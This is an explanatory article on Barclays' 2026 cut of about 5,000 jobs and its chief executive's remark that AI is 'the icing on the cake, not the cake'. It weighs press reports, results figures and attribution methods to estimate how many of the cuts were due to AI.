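# Barclays' "icing on the cake" remark about AI and its 2026 job cuts

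## What Barclays announced on 22 October 2026

On 22 October 2026, the British bank Barclays said it would cut about 5,000 jobs that year, roughly 5% of its staff. Its chief executive, CS Venkatakrishnan, said the bank would use artificial intelligence (AI) widely, but called it "the icing on the cake, not the cake". Several news outlets nonetheless gave AI as the reason for the cuts in their headlines. Barclays does not seem to have published a figure for jobs lost to AI, so the disagreement is about what share of the cuts is due to AI. A few basic facts about the cuts are also less settled than the headline number suggests.

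### Barclays and its two speakers

Barclays, based in London, is one of Britain's biggest banks. It runs high-street branches, lends to companies, manages money for rich clients and has a consumer bank in the United States. Its large investment bank trades shares, bonds and currencies and advises companies on deals. Barclays employed about 93,000 people worldwide at the end of 2025, according to *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估*, a report by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese news site DoNews.

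The two executives who spoke were Venkatakrishnan, the group chief executive, whom the London business press usually calls Venkat, and Anna Cross, the group finance director. The operator introduced Cross by that title on the results call a year earlier (Barclays, 2025), but many newspapers call her the chief financial officer, which is the same job.

### How many jobs, and by when

Cross told reporters she expected a reduction of "circa 5,000 full-time employees", according to Bot Mutiny's *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's report. She was most likely counting full-time equivalents (FTE), where two half-time posts count as one. A cut of 5,000 FTE could affect 5,000 full-time staff, or 4,000 full-time and 2,000 half-time staff, which would leave 6,000 people out of work or in new posts. The number of people affected is therefore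 probably somewhat above 5,000, though nobody outside the bank can say by how much.

The percentage comes from the slides Barclays published with its results, as 杨 reported. Dividing 5,000 by 93,000 gives 5.4%, which the bank rounded to 5%. Exactly 5% of 93,000 would be 4,650 jobs. Both job figures fit "about 5,000", and neither is more exact than that.

The 5,000 job cuts are the total for all of 2026. They include the roughly 1,000 jobs that Barclays cut between January and June, as *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026) states explicitly. That left about 4,000 cuts for the second half of the year, or 4.3% of the staff at the end of 2025.

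The pace of job cuts was due to rise about fourfold, from 1,000 in six months to 4,000 in the next six. *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings* (Norman, 2026) reports that Barclays placed those 4,000 in the third and fourth quarters. The third quarter had ended three weeks before the announcement, and neither executive has said on record how many people left during it. According to the Reuters report that Business Standard published as *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026), Cross told reporters that 1,000 roles had already gone and that the rest would go by the end of the year. Taken literally, this would mean 4,000 departures in the last ten weeks of 2026. The 1,000 was more likely the half-year count, the latest the bank had disclosed, and some of the 4,000 had probably left over the summer.

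On its second-quarter call in July, Barclays (2026) had told investors that it would use some of its strong first-half profit to pay for further cost actions later in the year. Management gave no number of jobs in that passage, but investors had reason to expect an announcement in the autumn.

A bank can reduce its staff by making people redundant, by not replacing those who resign or retire, or by moving work to an outside supplier. In their reported remarks, neither Cross nor Venkatakrishnan said how many of the 5,000 reductions fall into each category, or whether the figure is net of new hiring. If it is net and nothing else changes, Barclays should end 2026 with about 88,000 staff; if it is not, the year-end count could be higher even if the bank meets its plan.

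### Which parts of the bank

Venkatakrishnan said the cuts were "across the bank" and fell mainly on "operational and functional roles that service our business", Norman reported. He attributed them to several years of investment in technology.

Cross said about 60% of the bank's restructuring actions related to support functions, including a reduction in the number of developers. Support functions are the departments that serve the rest of the bank, such as technology, operations, finance and human resources. Restructuring actions are the steps Barclays is taking in 2026 to lower its future running costs. They include job cuts but may also include other measures.

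Some reports apply the 60% to jobs rather than actions. Human Resources Director's *Barclays cuts 5,000 jobs as it leans on AI to lower costs* (2026) applies it to the "roles affected", and Reuters applies it to the job cuts, which would mean that about 3,000 of the 5,000 jobs are in support functions. But Mawson and EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026) both report that Cross applied the percentage to actions. The Guardian's direct quotation of her remarks to reporters also uses "actions", so the version about roles looks like an inaccurate paraphrase.

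The two readings could differ by a fair amount. If Barclays measures its actions by the money they cost or save, support functions could account for 60% of the money but a smaller share of the people, because a software developer usually earns more than a cashier. If it counts the posts removed, the two readings agree and 3,000 is about right. In the reported remarks, Cross did not say which measure she meant, so 3,000 is best treated as a plausible guess.

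Cross singled out only one occupation, developers, and gave no number for them. She also discussed branches and call centres. Changes to branch staffing had cut the number of employees per branch by around 10% over the past year, and call-centre volumes had fallen by the same proportion, Mawson reported. These figures do not show how many of the 5,000 jobs were in branches or call centres.

The 5% is a share of Barclays' global workforce, and the bank has large operations outside Britain, so the cuts could fall anywhere. The follow-up article, *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking's AI job squeeze* (Norman, 2026), gave the same total and year-end deadline on 3 November. No breakdown by country or site has come to light since, nor has a timetable for consulting staff.

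### The results published the same day

Barclays disclosed the cuts alongside its results for July to September. The table compares the main figures with analysts' forecasts. The numbers are from 杨, and the year-on-year changes are from Mawson and Norman.

| | Third quarter of 2026 | Analysts' forecast | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | £7.37bn | £7.62bn | up 3% |
| Profit before tax | £2.32bn | £2.44bn | up 12% |
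| Investment bank income | £3.13bn | £3.32bn | up 1% |
| Fixed income, currencies and commodities trading | £1.01bn | £1.28bn | down 19% |
| Equities trading | £1.01bn | £0.84bn | up 47% |

Profit rose, but it was about 5% below the consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts, which newspapers rounded to £2.4bn. Bond and currency trading accounted for most of the shortfall. Income there was £270m below forecast, more than the whole bank's £250m income shortfall, while share trading did better than expected. "I am disappointed," Venkatakrishnan said of fixed income trading, as quoted by Business Standard. Barclays also set aside less money for loans that might go bad, which helped profit, as onvista's *Barclays steigert Gewinn weniger als gedacht* (2026) noted.

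The bank's cost-to-income ratio improved to 62%, from 63% a year before, meaning that Barclays spent £62 on operating costs for every £100 of income. The ratio fell because income grew, from about £7.2bn in the third quarter of 2025 to £7.4bn in the third quarter of 2026. Applying the ratios to those figures gives costs of roughly £4.5bn and £4.6bn, so, allowing for rounding, costs were flat or slightly up. That is what one would expect if most of the 4,000 later departures had still to happen, or had happened too recently to save much.

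Barclays also announced a £500m share buyback, which returns cash to shareholders by buying some of their shares. Buybacks leave fewer shares to divide the profit among, which is usually why earnings per share rise faster than profit. In these results, earnings per share rose 18% and profit for shareholders rose 13%.

Barclays still expected a return on tangible equity above 12% for the full year. This is the profit for shareholders as a percentage of their capital, excluding intangible assets such as goodwill (the premium a company has paid over the book value of businesses it bought). Bank executives and investors watch it closely. Lower staff costs raise it directly, because each pound not spent on salaries adds a pound of pre-tax profit on the same capital.

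Barclays was profitable and returning money to shareholders when it announced the cuts. The cuts are part of a wider cost programme, which Barclays expects to produce more than £1.1bn of gross efficiency savings in 2027. Gross savings are the costs removed, before subtracting inflation, new investment and other cost increases.

The date also had some political significance. Barclays was the first of the big British banks to report that season. Ingham (2026), in *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI*, pointed out that the chancellor, John Healey, was due to present a Budget on 28 October, six days after Barclays announced its rising profits, buyback and 5,000 job cuts. Reports the week before had said Healey planned to raise taxes on banks.

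### Where the executives said it

Accounts of the announcement differ in wording partly because Barclays made it several times over, to different audiences.

Barclays first released a results document and a set of slides. In this material, the bank said it was acting to "structurally reduce the cost base to generate capacity for investment", as quoted in The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026). Barclays also mentioned AI in the slides, together with a simpler organisation and more efficient operations.

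Barclays also held a results call for analysts and investors, and published on its website the prepared speech that executives read before taking questions. The speech includes Cross's sentence about 60% of the actions and Venkatakrishnan's line about icing. The icing line came in a passage on technology modernisation, which covered standardising data, renewing systems and simplifying processes. All of these can save labour without AI.

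Cross and Venkatakrishnan also spoke to reporters that day. Cross largely repeated her script. Reporters asked Venkatakrishnan how many of the cuts were directly linked to AI, which the speech had not made clear. His reply is recorded only in journalists' accounts, which differ.

The speech is the best source for the exact words of the "icing" remark, since Barclays chose them in advance and published them. The answer to reporters bears more directly on how many jobs AI replaced, but it was unscripted, and the fullest version comes through the Guardian and then Bot Mutiny. A newspaper's summary of either is weaker evidence still, as how newspapers treated Cross's 60% figure shows.

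## What the chief executive meant by "icing on the cake"

Venkatakrishnan most likely meant that AI is useful only where Barclays has already renewed the systems it relies on. That does not show how many of the 5,000 jobs AI replaced, although people have often taken the remark as an answer to that question.

### The wording and the setting

In the prepared speech for the results call, Venkatakrishnan said Barclays "will employ AI at scale", but that AI is "the icing on the cake, not the cake". Mawson gives the fullest version of the sentence.

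He probably said it to reporters as well. Norman quotes the icing line without saying where it comes from, shortly after a quotation about the cuts that begins "They're across the bank", which sounds like the answer to a question. City AM, the London newspaper that ran the article, last updated it at 8:46 that morning. If Barclays had put the written speech online by then, Norman could have taken the line from there instead.

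The setting affects the remark's meaning. Investors hearing about the bank's technology plans might have wanted to know whether Barclays was keeping up with AI and whether AI would save money quickly. The first half of the sentence would have reassured them, because "at scale" means across the whole organisation, not just in a few trials. The second half would have warned them that Barclays had other work to pay for. A reporter who had just asked about job cuts would hear the same words as a comment on whether AI was to blame.

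### What the cake was

The cake was the technology overhaul that Mawson describes: standardised data, modernised infrastructure and simpler processes. In the Newsweek article *AI is coming for bankers*, Cameron (2026) quotes Venkatakrishnan on "deep investments" in "modernizing" and "harmonizing our systems". Harmonizing means getting separate systems to work in the same way.

Work of this kind saves labour in ordinary ways. Take a customer with a current account, a credit card and a mortgage. If three systems hold the customer's address in three formats, someone has to correct it three times when the customer moves, and someone else has to sort out the mismatches. With standardised data, one correction is enough. An old system might only pass on its records overnight, in a batch, so that staff spend the morning chasing yesterday's errors, while a modern one can answer another program straight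 away. Simplifying a process might mean that a loan needs two approvals and not five. (These are typical cases at large banks, not examples that Barclays gave.)

The same work also makes AI more useful. A program that answers customers' questions will give wrong answers if it draws on three conflicting records, and it can't answer at all if it can't access the old system.

Venkatakrishnan did not say what the cake was a measure of. It could be money saved, jobs removed, effort required or importance to the bank's strategy, and AI could be a small part of one and a large part of another. That leaves room for at least four readings:

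- Size: AI contributes little to the savings or the job cuts.
- Order: AI works only once the bank has renewed the systems beneath it.
- Time: AI has contributed little so far but may do more later.
- Purpose: AI is a welcome extra, and not the reason for the programme.

These meanings are compatible, and Venkatakrishnan may have intended more than one. But they have different implications for the 5,000 jobs, and his other remarks support some much better than others.

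### Order

The evidence is strongest for reading the remark as being about order. A baker has to finish the cake before icing it, and Venkatakrishnan also made a similar point without the metaphor. *Indian American banker CS Venkatakrishnan leads Barclays’ AI push* (Chowdhury, 2026), an article for the news site The American Bazaar, quotes him as saying of AI, "Where the infrastructure is modern, we've been applying it here."

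Chowdhury goes further and reports that the chief executive stressed that AI can't deliver its full benefits without the underlying infrastructure. Cameron similarly presents the modernisation as a way to integrate AI more fully. Both are the journalists' summaries. The direct quotation shows that Barclays has put AI into its modern systems, but not that AI had failed in the older ones. Still, the two journalists understood him in much the same way, and their interpretation fits the speech.

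The metaphor is a slightly odd way to say that AI depends on the overhaul. People usually make that kind of point by talking about foundations, which doesn't imply that the house built on them is a minor addition. Icing is thin and optional, so the image also suggests that AI matters less than the overhaul, not only that it comes later.

### Size

That suggestion is the main support for the size reading. "Not the cake" is a flat denial that AI is the main thing, whatever that is. Venkatakrishnan may have been including AI when he attributed the cuts to years of investment in technology, but he chose the broader word.

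Other remarks suggest that AI matters more. According to Chowdhury, the chief executive said that AI "has an important role to play", which doesn't fit well with the idea that it hardly contributes. In the same speech, Cross linked a reduction in developers to AI.

"At scale" describes how widely the bank uses AI, not how much labour AI saves, so the phrase does not rule out the size reading. Suppose an AI assistant saved each of Barclays' 93,000 employees ten minutes in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. The total would equal the working time of about 2,000 full-time staff, or two-fifths of the announced cuts, but no single employee would have become unnecessary. The bank could cut 2,000 jobs only if managers rearranged the work so that fewer people did it, and they might prefer to cut none and let everyone get a bit more done.

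The metaphor suggests that AI accounts for the smaller part of the gains, but it doesn't show how small, since 5% and 45% would both fit. The chief executive's answer to reporters about what drove "the bulk" of the gains is more direct evidence.

### Why a late step can still remove most of the jobs

A finishing touch doesn't necessarily do less good than the groundwork. But people tend to assume it does, so they easily confuse the order of the steps with the size of their benefits.

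A hypothetical bank has a department of 100 people who check documents from new business customers. It keeps its customer records in four systems that don't match. The bank tries an AI tool that compares the documents with the records, but the tool makes so many mistakes that staff have to redo its work. The bank then spends two years putting all the records into one format. This ends some duplicate checking, so the bank cuts 10 jobs. The AI tool now works properly, and the bank cuts another 60.

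In this example, the bank's chief executive could fairly call AI the icing because it came last and was useless until the data was clean. Yet AI removed 60 of the 70 jobs. If cleaning the data had removed 60 jobs and the AI tool 10, the chief executive could have given the same speech, because the order would be the same, but AI would have removed one-sixth as many jobs.

The example also shows why two people can disagree about AI's share without either getting a fact wrong. In the original version, none of the 70 jobs would have gone if the bank had never cleaned its data, and only 10 would have gone if it had never bought the AI tool. An executive can therefore say that all 70 cuts depended on modernisation, while a critic can say that 60 depended on AI. Their figures add up to 130 because 60 of the cuts needed both steps.

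This probably applies to some Barclays departments more than others. Tools that help developers write software work mainly on program code, so they may depend less on standardised customer data than a tool for checking accounts does. If so, the order reading is weakest for developers, the only occupation Cross named.

### Time

Venkatakrishnan said that AI "may have a more important role to play in the future", according to Chowdhury. This partly supports reading "icing on the cake" as a remark about timing, since it suggests that AI's role could grow later. But "may" is cautious, and he gave no date or amount.

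The other half, that AI has done little so far, has less support. In the same quotation he said that AI already has an important role, and "we've been applying it" describes use that started before October. The "will" in "will employ AI at scale" could mean that large-scale use had yet to begin, but it could equally be the ordinary way to announce a policy already under way.

The order reading also implies that AI's role would grow over time. If AI works only on modern systems, Barclays can use it in more places as it renews its systems. Venkatakrishnan said the bank would continue to invest in technology, so AI's share of any later job cuts could be larger than in 2026, even if the AI tools got no better. The icing remark is best read as a description of the bank in autumn 2026, and it may not fit any cuts in 2027 or 2028.

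### Purpose

In everyday English, "the icing on the cake" is a welcome extra that improves something already good. On this reading, Barclays would have renewed its systems and cut its costs anyway, and AI was a bonus.

The bank's documents fit this fairly well. In them, Barclays says it aims to free up money for investment through technology in general. *Barclays likely to cut about 5 pc of workforce in AI era* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, quotes the results announcement on "technology-enabled FTE reductions". (IANS calls it the second-quarter announcement, but the figures it quotes are for the third quarter.) A Barclays spokesperson told Cameron that the bank was making the changes to build the workforce and skills its strategy needed, a reason that also does not mention AI.

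The News International gives AI a larger role, reporting that Barclays attributed the reductions to a streamlined organisation and AI-driven efficiencies. But this is a paraphrase. The document that IANS quotes uses the bank's own phrase, "technology-enabled", which is broader than "AI-driven" and the better guide. AI can also cause job cuts without being their purpose. A bank that only wants to save money might find that AI is the cheapest way to do it, and most of the cuts would then be due to AI even though nobody had set out to replace staff with it.

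AI could also be part of the purpose of the cuts without replacing anyone. In the passage IANS quotes, Barclays does not say what it will invest in. If some of the money goes to AI, the bank is partly cutting jobs to pay for it.

The purpose reading is a plausible account of the whole programme, but it fits the sentence less well. On that reading, the cake is the cost-cutting programme, whereas in the speech it was the technology overhaul.

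### Headlines that left out "not the cake"

Most readers saw the remark in a news report, often shortened. None of the headlines from Mawson, Norman, Cameron, Business Standard, Euronews (*Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI*, 2026) or Collins (*Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs while handing work over to AI*, 2026) includes the words "not the cake".

Mawson and Collins quoted only "icing on the cake" in their headlines. The effect is clearest in Collins's headline for the technology site TechRadar, which says that Barclays is handing work over to AI and that its chief executive calls AI "icing on the cake". The summary line supplied with the article attributes the job cuts to AI. With no mention of the technology overhaul, readers have to guess what the cake is, and the most obvious guess is the job cuts. Venkatakrishnan then seems to be calling AI a bonus for the bank on top of 5,000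 redundancies. In the full sentence he was playing AI down, but without three more words he seems to be celebrating it.

Mawson's headline has the same gap but does less harm, because the article gives the whole sentence and explains the overhaul.

The other four headlines leave out the remark, and three of them connect the cuts directly to AI. Business Standard calls the cuts part of an "AI-led cost drive", Norman's headline says the bank is "banking on AI savings", and the Euronews headline says Barclays "turns to AI". The Euronews summary says the bank is turning to AI "and other technology", but the headline omits the other technology, which is roughly what Venkatakrishnan meant by the cake. The fourth headline, Cameron's "AI is coming for bankers", is about the whole industry.

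Dropping the first half of the sentence creates the opposite distortion, making AI look more marginal than it did in the speech. Norman and Chowdhury both report the contrast between icing and cake but leave out "at scale".

Cameron quotes both halves of the chief executive's sentence, but far apart. "AI at scale" appears near the top, where the cuts are announced, and reads as the strategy behind them. The "icing on the cake" remark comes much later, after an academic warns against attributing all 5,000 cuts to AI, and Cameron adds that critics had used the remark against the bank. A reader who stopped after the opening paragraphs would have learned that the chief executive linked the cuts to AI, but not that he had qualified the link in the same sentence.

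### Whether the position was new

It is unclear whether Venkatakrishnan had ranked AI behind modernisation before October 2026. If he had been saying so for years, the remark would reflect a settled view about technology, but if he first said it on the day he announced 5,000 job cuts, it would be easier to suspect that he wanted to soften the news.

The overhaul predated the autumn cuts, so Barclays did not invent it to explain them. The chief executive said the investments went back "a number of years", a period that partly falls under the three-year plan Barclays presented in February 2024. On Barclays' *BCS Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, he reviewed two years of progress under that plan and introduced targets for the next three years. By October, IANS reported, he was telling investors that the original plan had one quarter left.

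The remark was scripted, not improvised in reply to a hostile question. But the people who drafted the speech knew it would accompany a large job cut, and they may well have expected the question about AI.

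## How much of the reduction Barclays attributed to AI

Barclays attributed some of its 5,000 job cuts to AI but did not say how many. Press reports of the announcement contain no figure from the bank, and it does not appear to have given one since. In February 2026 Venkatakrishnan said AI would make the bank more productive, for example by helping it design products better and faster, but the Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that he gave no details of how many jobs would be lost as a result.

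The executives' remarks in October show that Barclays attributed some, but not all, of the 5,000 cuts to AI. Cross linked a reduction in developers to AI, and Venkatakrishnan said that not all of the cuts were due to it, according to a BBC report relayed by Human Resources Director. His statement contradicts dpa-AFX's *Barclays streicht nach Gewinnplus 5.000 Jobs* (2026), a German news agency report whose opening sentence presents all 5,000 cuts as a result of the bank's growing use of AI.

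### The answer to reporters

On a call with journalists on 22 October, Venkatakrishnan was asked how many of the cuts were linked to advances in AI. The Guardian's report, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, has the fullest version of his reply. He said the bank had been making "deep investments" in technology and simplifying its processes, and that this was "driving the bulk of the efficiency gains that you've seen so far." He then said that AI was important and might become more so. Human Resources Director and 财联社's *巴克莱宣布裁员5000人，英国工会斥其以AI为借口抛弃员工* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news service, both state that he also used the icing line on this call.

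Reporters asked him about jobs, and he answered about efficiency gains. The two overlap, but a bank can also become more efficient without cutting jobs, for example by closing an office or cancelling a software contract. He also said "so far", and the only cuts Barclays had confirmed by then were the 1,000 from the first half of the year, so his answer may not apply to the other 4,000.

"The bulk" normally means more than half. If more than half of the 1,000 confirmed cuts came from technology investment and simpler processes, AI accounted for fewer than 500 of them. The same reasoning gives fewer than 2,500 for the whole programme. These estimates assume that jobs fell in proportion to efficiency gains, that the later cuts resemble the earlier ones, and that Venkatakrishnan was not counting AI as technology. The last assumption is fairly safe because he went on to discuss AI separately,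 but the other two are guesses.

His answer is still the best evidence of how the bank's leadership ranked the causes, and he put AI second. According to 财联社, Cross told analysts that the restructuring in the third and fourth quarters was substantial and involved both a leaner organisation and the effects of AI, but she did not rank the two.

### Cross's sentence about developers

Cross made the clearest link between AI and particular jobs in her prepared speech. She said around 60% of the bank's restructuring actions related to support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive".

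The sentence could mean that AI explains the reduction in developers and that the rest of the 60% has other causes. It could also mean that AI is making support staff in general more productive, with developers as one example. The phrase "our people" slightly favours the broader meaning, but the words about AI come directly after "fewer developers", and EconoTimes took them to be about developers only. The narrower meaning is more likely, and it is also safer to rely on because it attributes less to AI.

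A bank does not have to cut developers because AI makes them more productive, or other staff because an AI assistant saves them time. If an AI coding tool let each of 1,000 developers produce 25% more, a bank could get the same amount of software from 800 people, or keep all 1,000 and get 25% more. Most large banks have many systems they want to improve, so cutting to 800 would be a decision about costs, which AI makes possible but does not force.

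Some of the developer posts may also have gone because Barclays had spent years renewing its systems, even though Cross mentioned only AI. A bank usually needs extra developers while it runs the old and new systems side by side, and when it switches off an old system, it no longer needs the people who maintained it. However, Venkatakrishnan said the bank would continue to invest in technology, so the work had not simply run out.

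### What the 60% could mean in jobs

If "actions" means job cuts, 3,000 of the 5,000 posts are in support functions and 2,000 in the rest of the bank. But the percentage could measure at least two other things.

The 60% may apply only to the job cuts in the second half of the year. Human Resources Director reports that Barclays used the figure this way in its results presentation. The second half accounts for about 4,000 cuts, and 60% of that is 2,400. The first 1,000 cuts could have been in any part of the bank, so the total for support functions over the whole year would be between 2,400 and 3,400. The article is not very reliable on this point, because it is inconsistent about what the 60% measures.

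The 60% could instead be a share of money. In its results document, Barclays reported "structural cost actions" of £201m in the third quarter and planned about £300m more in the fourth, according to IANS. This is restructuring spending, which typically includes a large amount of redundancy pay. If Cross meant the same actions, 60% is a share of roughly £500m, and the number of jobs depends on how much each one costs to cut. Removing a developer in London might cost twice as much as removing a cashier. If the posts covered by the 60% cost twice as much to cut as the rest, they would make up only 43% of the total, or about 2,140.

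Support posts could also cost less to remove than other posts. According to Human Resources Director, the BBC reported that the reductions centred on the UK retail bank but that a significant share would fall in India, where Barclays does some back-office work for its British operations. Salaries there are usually lower. If the average support post cost half as much to remove as other posts, 60% of the money would cover 75% of the posts, or 3,750.

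| What the 60% measures | Jobs cut in support functions | Jobs cut in the rest of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| All job cuts in 2026 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Job cuts in the second half only | 2,400 to 3,400 | 1,600 to 2,600 |
| Money, if a support post costs twice as much to cut | about 2,140 | about 2,860 |
| Money, if a support post costs half as much to cut | 3,750 | 1,250 |

The last two rows use invented cost ratios and assume that all the money is spent on job cuts. They show only that 3,000 could be several hundred too high or too low.

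The figure of 3,000 counts lost posts by department, whatever the cause, so even if it is exactly right, it is not an estimate of the jobs lost to AI. In finance or human resources, for example, a bank can cut posts by merging teams or replacing old software. The 3,000 includes some developers, but Cross did not say how many.

The 3,000 figure is also not a strict upper limit, because AI could have removed jobs outside the support functions, for example among the staff who answer customers' questions or prepare documents for company loans. But for AI's total to exceed 3,000, it would have to account for nearly all the support posts or for a large number elsewhere, which would be hard to reconcile with Venkatakrishnan's answer about "the bulk" of the gains. That answer, rather than the 60%, is the reason to think the true figure is probably well below 3,000.

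### Call centres, branches and the organisation

Cross also described changes in how Barclays serves its customers, which Mawson reports in the most detail. The table lists these changes along with the developers and the simpler organisation, grouped by the cause the bank named.

| Change | Size | Cause Barclays named | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer developers | No figure | AI | AI |
| Fewer calls to call centres | Down 10% in a year | Better technology for customers | Technology; AI's part unclear |
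| More productive call-centre staff | No figure | Better technology in the call centres | Technology; AI's part unclear |
| Fewer staff in each branch | Down about 10% in a year | Changes to branch staffing | Organisation |
| A simpler organisation | No figure | Reports differ | Cannot be sorted |

Customers phone a bank less when they can do more for themselves. Banks let customers freeze a lost card in a phone app long before they had modern AI, though an AI chatbot might also answer questions that would otherwise need a call. In Mawson's account, Cross credited "customer-facing technology" and did not name AI, although she did name it when she spoke about developers. That suggests older technology accounted for most of the drop in calls, but only weakly, because Mawson was summarising and "technology" can include AI.

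The same uncertainty applies inside the call centres. Staff could be getting through more calls because one screen now shows a customer's accounts together, or because an AI tool writes up each call. Barclays may well have introduced both.

These figures do not translate directly into jobs. If calls fell by 10%, a call centre with 1,000 staff would need 900 to provide the same service, or about 857 if each of them could also handle 5% more calls. But the easy calls tend to disappear first and the remaining ones take longer, so the real saving would probably be smaller. The bank might also keep some of the spare staff to shorten the queue.

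The cut in branch staffing looks the most clearly organisational. If a typical branch had ten employees and now has nine, the bank has changed how it staffs branches, perhaps by having cashiers also open accounts and handle loan enquiries. Technology may also be a cause, because a branch needs fewer staff when its customers bank by phone. The average per branch is a poor guide to total jobs because it leaves out the number of branches. If Barclays also closed some branches, total branch staff fell by more than 10%.

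Cross's percentages for both the call centres and the branches are comparisons with a year earlier, so they cover part of 2025. Some of the gains may therefore already have shown up in earlier staff numbers, and any posts lost before January are not part of the 5,000.

The last row of the table is the hardest to sort. Simplifying an organisation often means removing layers of managers, which needs no new technology. A department could, for example, go from six managers in charge of four people each to three in charge of eight each. The News International lists "organizational streamlining" and AI-driven efficiencies as two separate causes, which fits what Cross told analysts. But 杨 reports that the bank's slides described AI as a way to streamline the organisation. If an AI tool compiles the weekly reports that a manager used to write, the bank might cut that manager's post partly because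 of AI. The sources do not give enough detail to say how often this happened, if it happened at all.

Barclays' own statements support attributing only the reduction in developers to AI. Norman quotes Venkatakrishnan's general explanation for the cuts, which was investment in technology over a number of years. That could explain almost everything else in the table.

### The counterfactual test

Sorting changes in this way treats each job cut as having one cause, but many have several. Attribution means saying what share of a cut is due to a given cause. The usual test is to compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause, keeping everything else the same.

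The number of Barclays job cuts due to AI would be the 5,000 the bank expects to make minus the number it would have made without AI. If it would have cut 4,200 jobs anyway, AI would account for 800, or 16%. The 5,000 figure is public, but the number of cuts without AI can only be estimated.

The test can attribute the same job cut to two causes. In the earlier example of the document-checking department, 60 of the 70 posts went only because the bank had both clean data and the AI tool. If either had been missing, those 60 posts would have stayed, so the test attributes all 60 to the data and all 60 to AI.

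This weakens any attempt to calculate AI's share by subtraction. Suppose Venkatakrishnan was right that technology investment and simpler processes drove most of the gains, and suppose they were necessary for 80% of the job cuts. AI could still have been necessary for half of the cuts, rather than only 20%, because many cuts could have required both. The figure of fewer than 2,500 jobs depends on the shares adding up to 100%, but under this test they can add up to more.

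A bank that wanted the shares to add up to the total could divide the credit using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. It would consider every possible order of introducing the causes, count the jobs that go when each cause is added, and average each cause's count across all the orders. In the document-checking department, this splits the 60 shared jobs equally, so AI is credited with 30 jobs and the data with 40, including the 10 it removed alone. The rule is reasonable, but it is a convention, and another bank could choose a different rule and report a different share from the same facts.

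Barclays could estimate AI's share of the reduction better than outsiders can, by comparing teams that received an AI tool early with similar teams that received it late. If the early teams lost 10% of their posts and the late ones 4%, the tool would be a plausible cause of the difference. Cross may have had evidence of this kind when she said AI was making people more productive, but she is not reported to have given any.

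Even a good estimate would miss the jobs that the bank never created. If Barclays had planned to hire 300 developers and decided that AI made them unnecessary, AI would have reduced employment by 300 without adding to the count of existing posts cut. AI's effect on employment at the bank could therefore be larger than its share of the 5,000, or smaller if the bank hired staff to build and check its AI tools.

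The test also has difficulty when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Suppose the bank closes a branch in the same month that a machine takes over its counter work. The cashier would have lost the job even if only one of these had happened, so the test counts neither as a cause.

Something similar could be true of the whole programme. If Barclays had already decided how much money to save, it might have cut about as many jobs without AI, only different ones. A developer could then lose a job to an AI coding tool while AI added almost nothing to the total, because without the tool the bank would have cut a post in finance instead. If the savings from AI led the bank to aim for deeper cuts than it otherwise would have, AI's share would be larger. The answer depends partly on when Barclays set its cost targets and whether it raised them as its AI tools improved.

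## The cost-cutting programme behind the cuts

Barclays had promised investors large savings well before October 2026, and those promises are probably the main reason it cut jobs that year. But the targets only set how much the bank should save, so they don't explain why it cut as many as 5,000 jobs or why most of the cuts came in the second half of the year. Barclays was also already counting on AI for some of the savings when it set the latest targets in February.

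### Two savings plans

In February 2024, after cutting 5,000 jobs in 2023, Barclays announced plans to cut its costs by £2bn, Fortune (2024) reported. The deadline was the end of 2026, and the bank was ahead of schedule. Barclays' *2025 Results Announcement* (2026) reports savings of £1.7bn in the first two years, including £0.7bn in 2025 against a target of about £0.5bn.

With that plan nearly complete, Barclays announced another in February 2026, for about £2bn of gross efficiency savings between 2026 and 2028. Cross told investors the savings would be split roughly evenly across the three years, according to Barclays' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). About £0.2bn would come from Tesco Bank, which Barclays had bought from the supermarket in 2024 and was still combining with its own business. The two plans overlap in 2026, so they total about £3.7bn over five years rather than £4bn.

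In July, management said it would spend some of the strong first-half profit on further cost-cutting measures. In October, it forecast savings of more than £1.1bn in 2027.

| Year | Gross efficiency savings | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £1.0bn | Achieved |
| 2025 | £0.7bn | Achieved |
| 2026 | About £0.7bn | Planned in February 2026 |
| 2027 | About £0.7bn, then more than £1.1bn | Planned in February 2026, then forecast in October |
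| 2028 | About £0.7bn | Planned in February 2026 |

The forecast for 2027 therefore rose by about 65% in eight months. Either Barclays had found more to save, or it had brought forward savings it had planned for 2028. If it saved £0.7bn in 2026 and £1.1bn in 2027, it would need only another £0.2bn in 2028 to reach the original £2bn.

The second explanation fits slightly better. Barclays confirmed its 2028 targets in October, according to the headline of dpa-AFX's *Barclays Q3 Results Rise, To Buy Back £500 Mln Shares* (2026), and the £2bn is part of its 2028 cost target. However, Barclays could have confirmed the target while privately expecting to beat it.

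### What the savings were for

The most prominent of these targets was for return on tangible equity, which Barclays aimed to raise from 11.3% in 2025 to more than 12% in 2026 and more than 14% in 2028. It also planned to cut its cost-to-income ratio from 61% to the high 50s in 2026 and the low 50s in 2028, and to return more than £15bn to shareholders over the three years.

By a rough calculation, cutting 5,000 jobs could provide about a third of the increase in return on tangible equity that Barclays wanted. The bank had £56.8bn of tangible equity at the end of 2025, so raising the return from 12% to 14% would take about £1.1bn of extra profit after tax. If each job cost the bank £100,000 a year, the cuts would save £500m before tax, or about £395m after tax at the bank's 2025 rate of 21%. That would add 0.7 percentage points to the return.

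The cuts would help that much only if Barclays kept all the savings as profit, which it did not intend to do. In February, Cross said the bank planned to double its annual investment, excluding acquisitions, by 2027, with a focus on technology and fee-earning businesses. Barclays later forecast the £1.1bn of savings for the same year. The timing fits the purpose it gave in October, to reduce its cost base and make room for investment.

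Some coverage described the cuts in these terms. The headline and summary of Libre Mercado's *Barclays gana un 17% más hasta septiembre* (2026) mention a "structural reduction of the cost base" (in Spanish) but not AI. EconoTimes mentioned AI but presented it as part of a wider effort to lower costs and fund investment.

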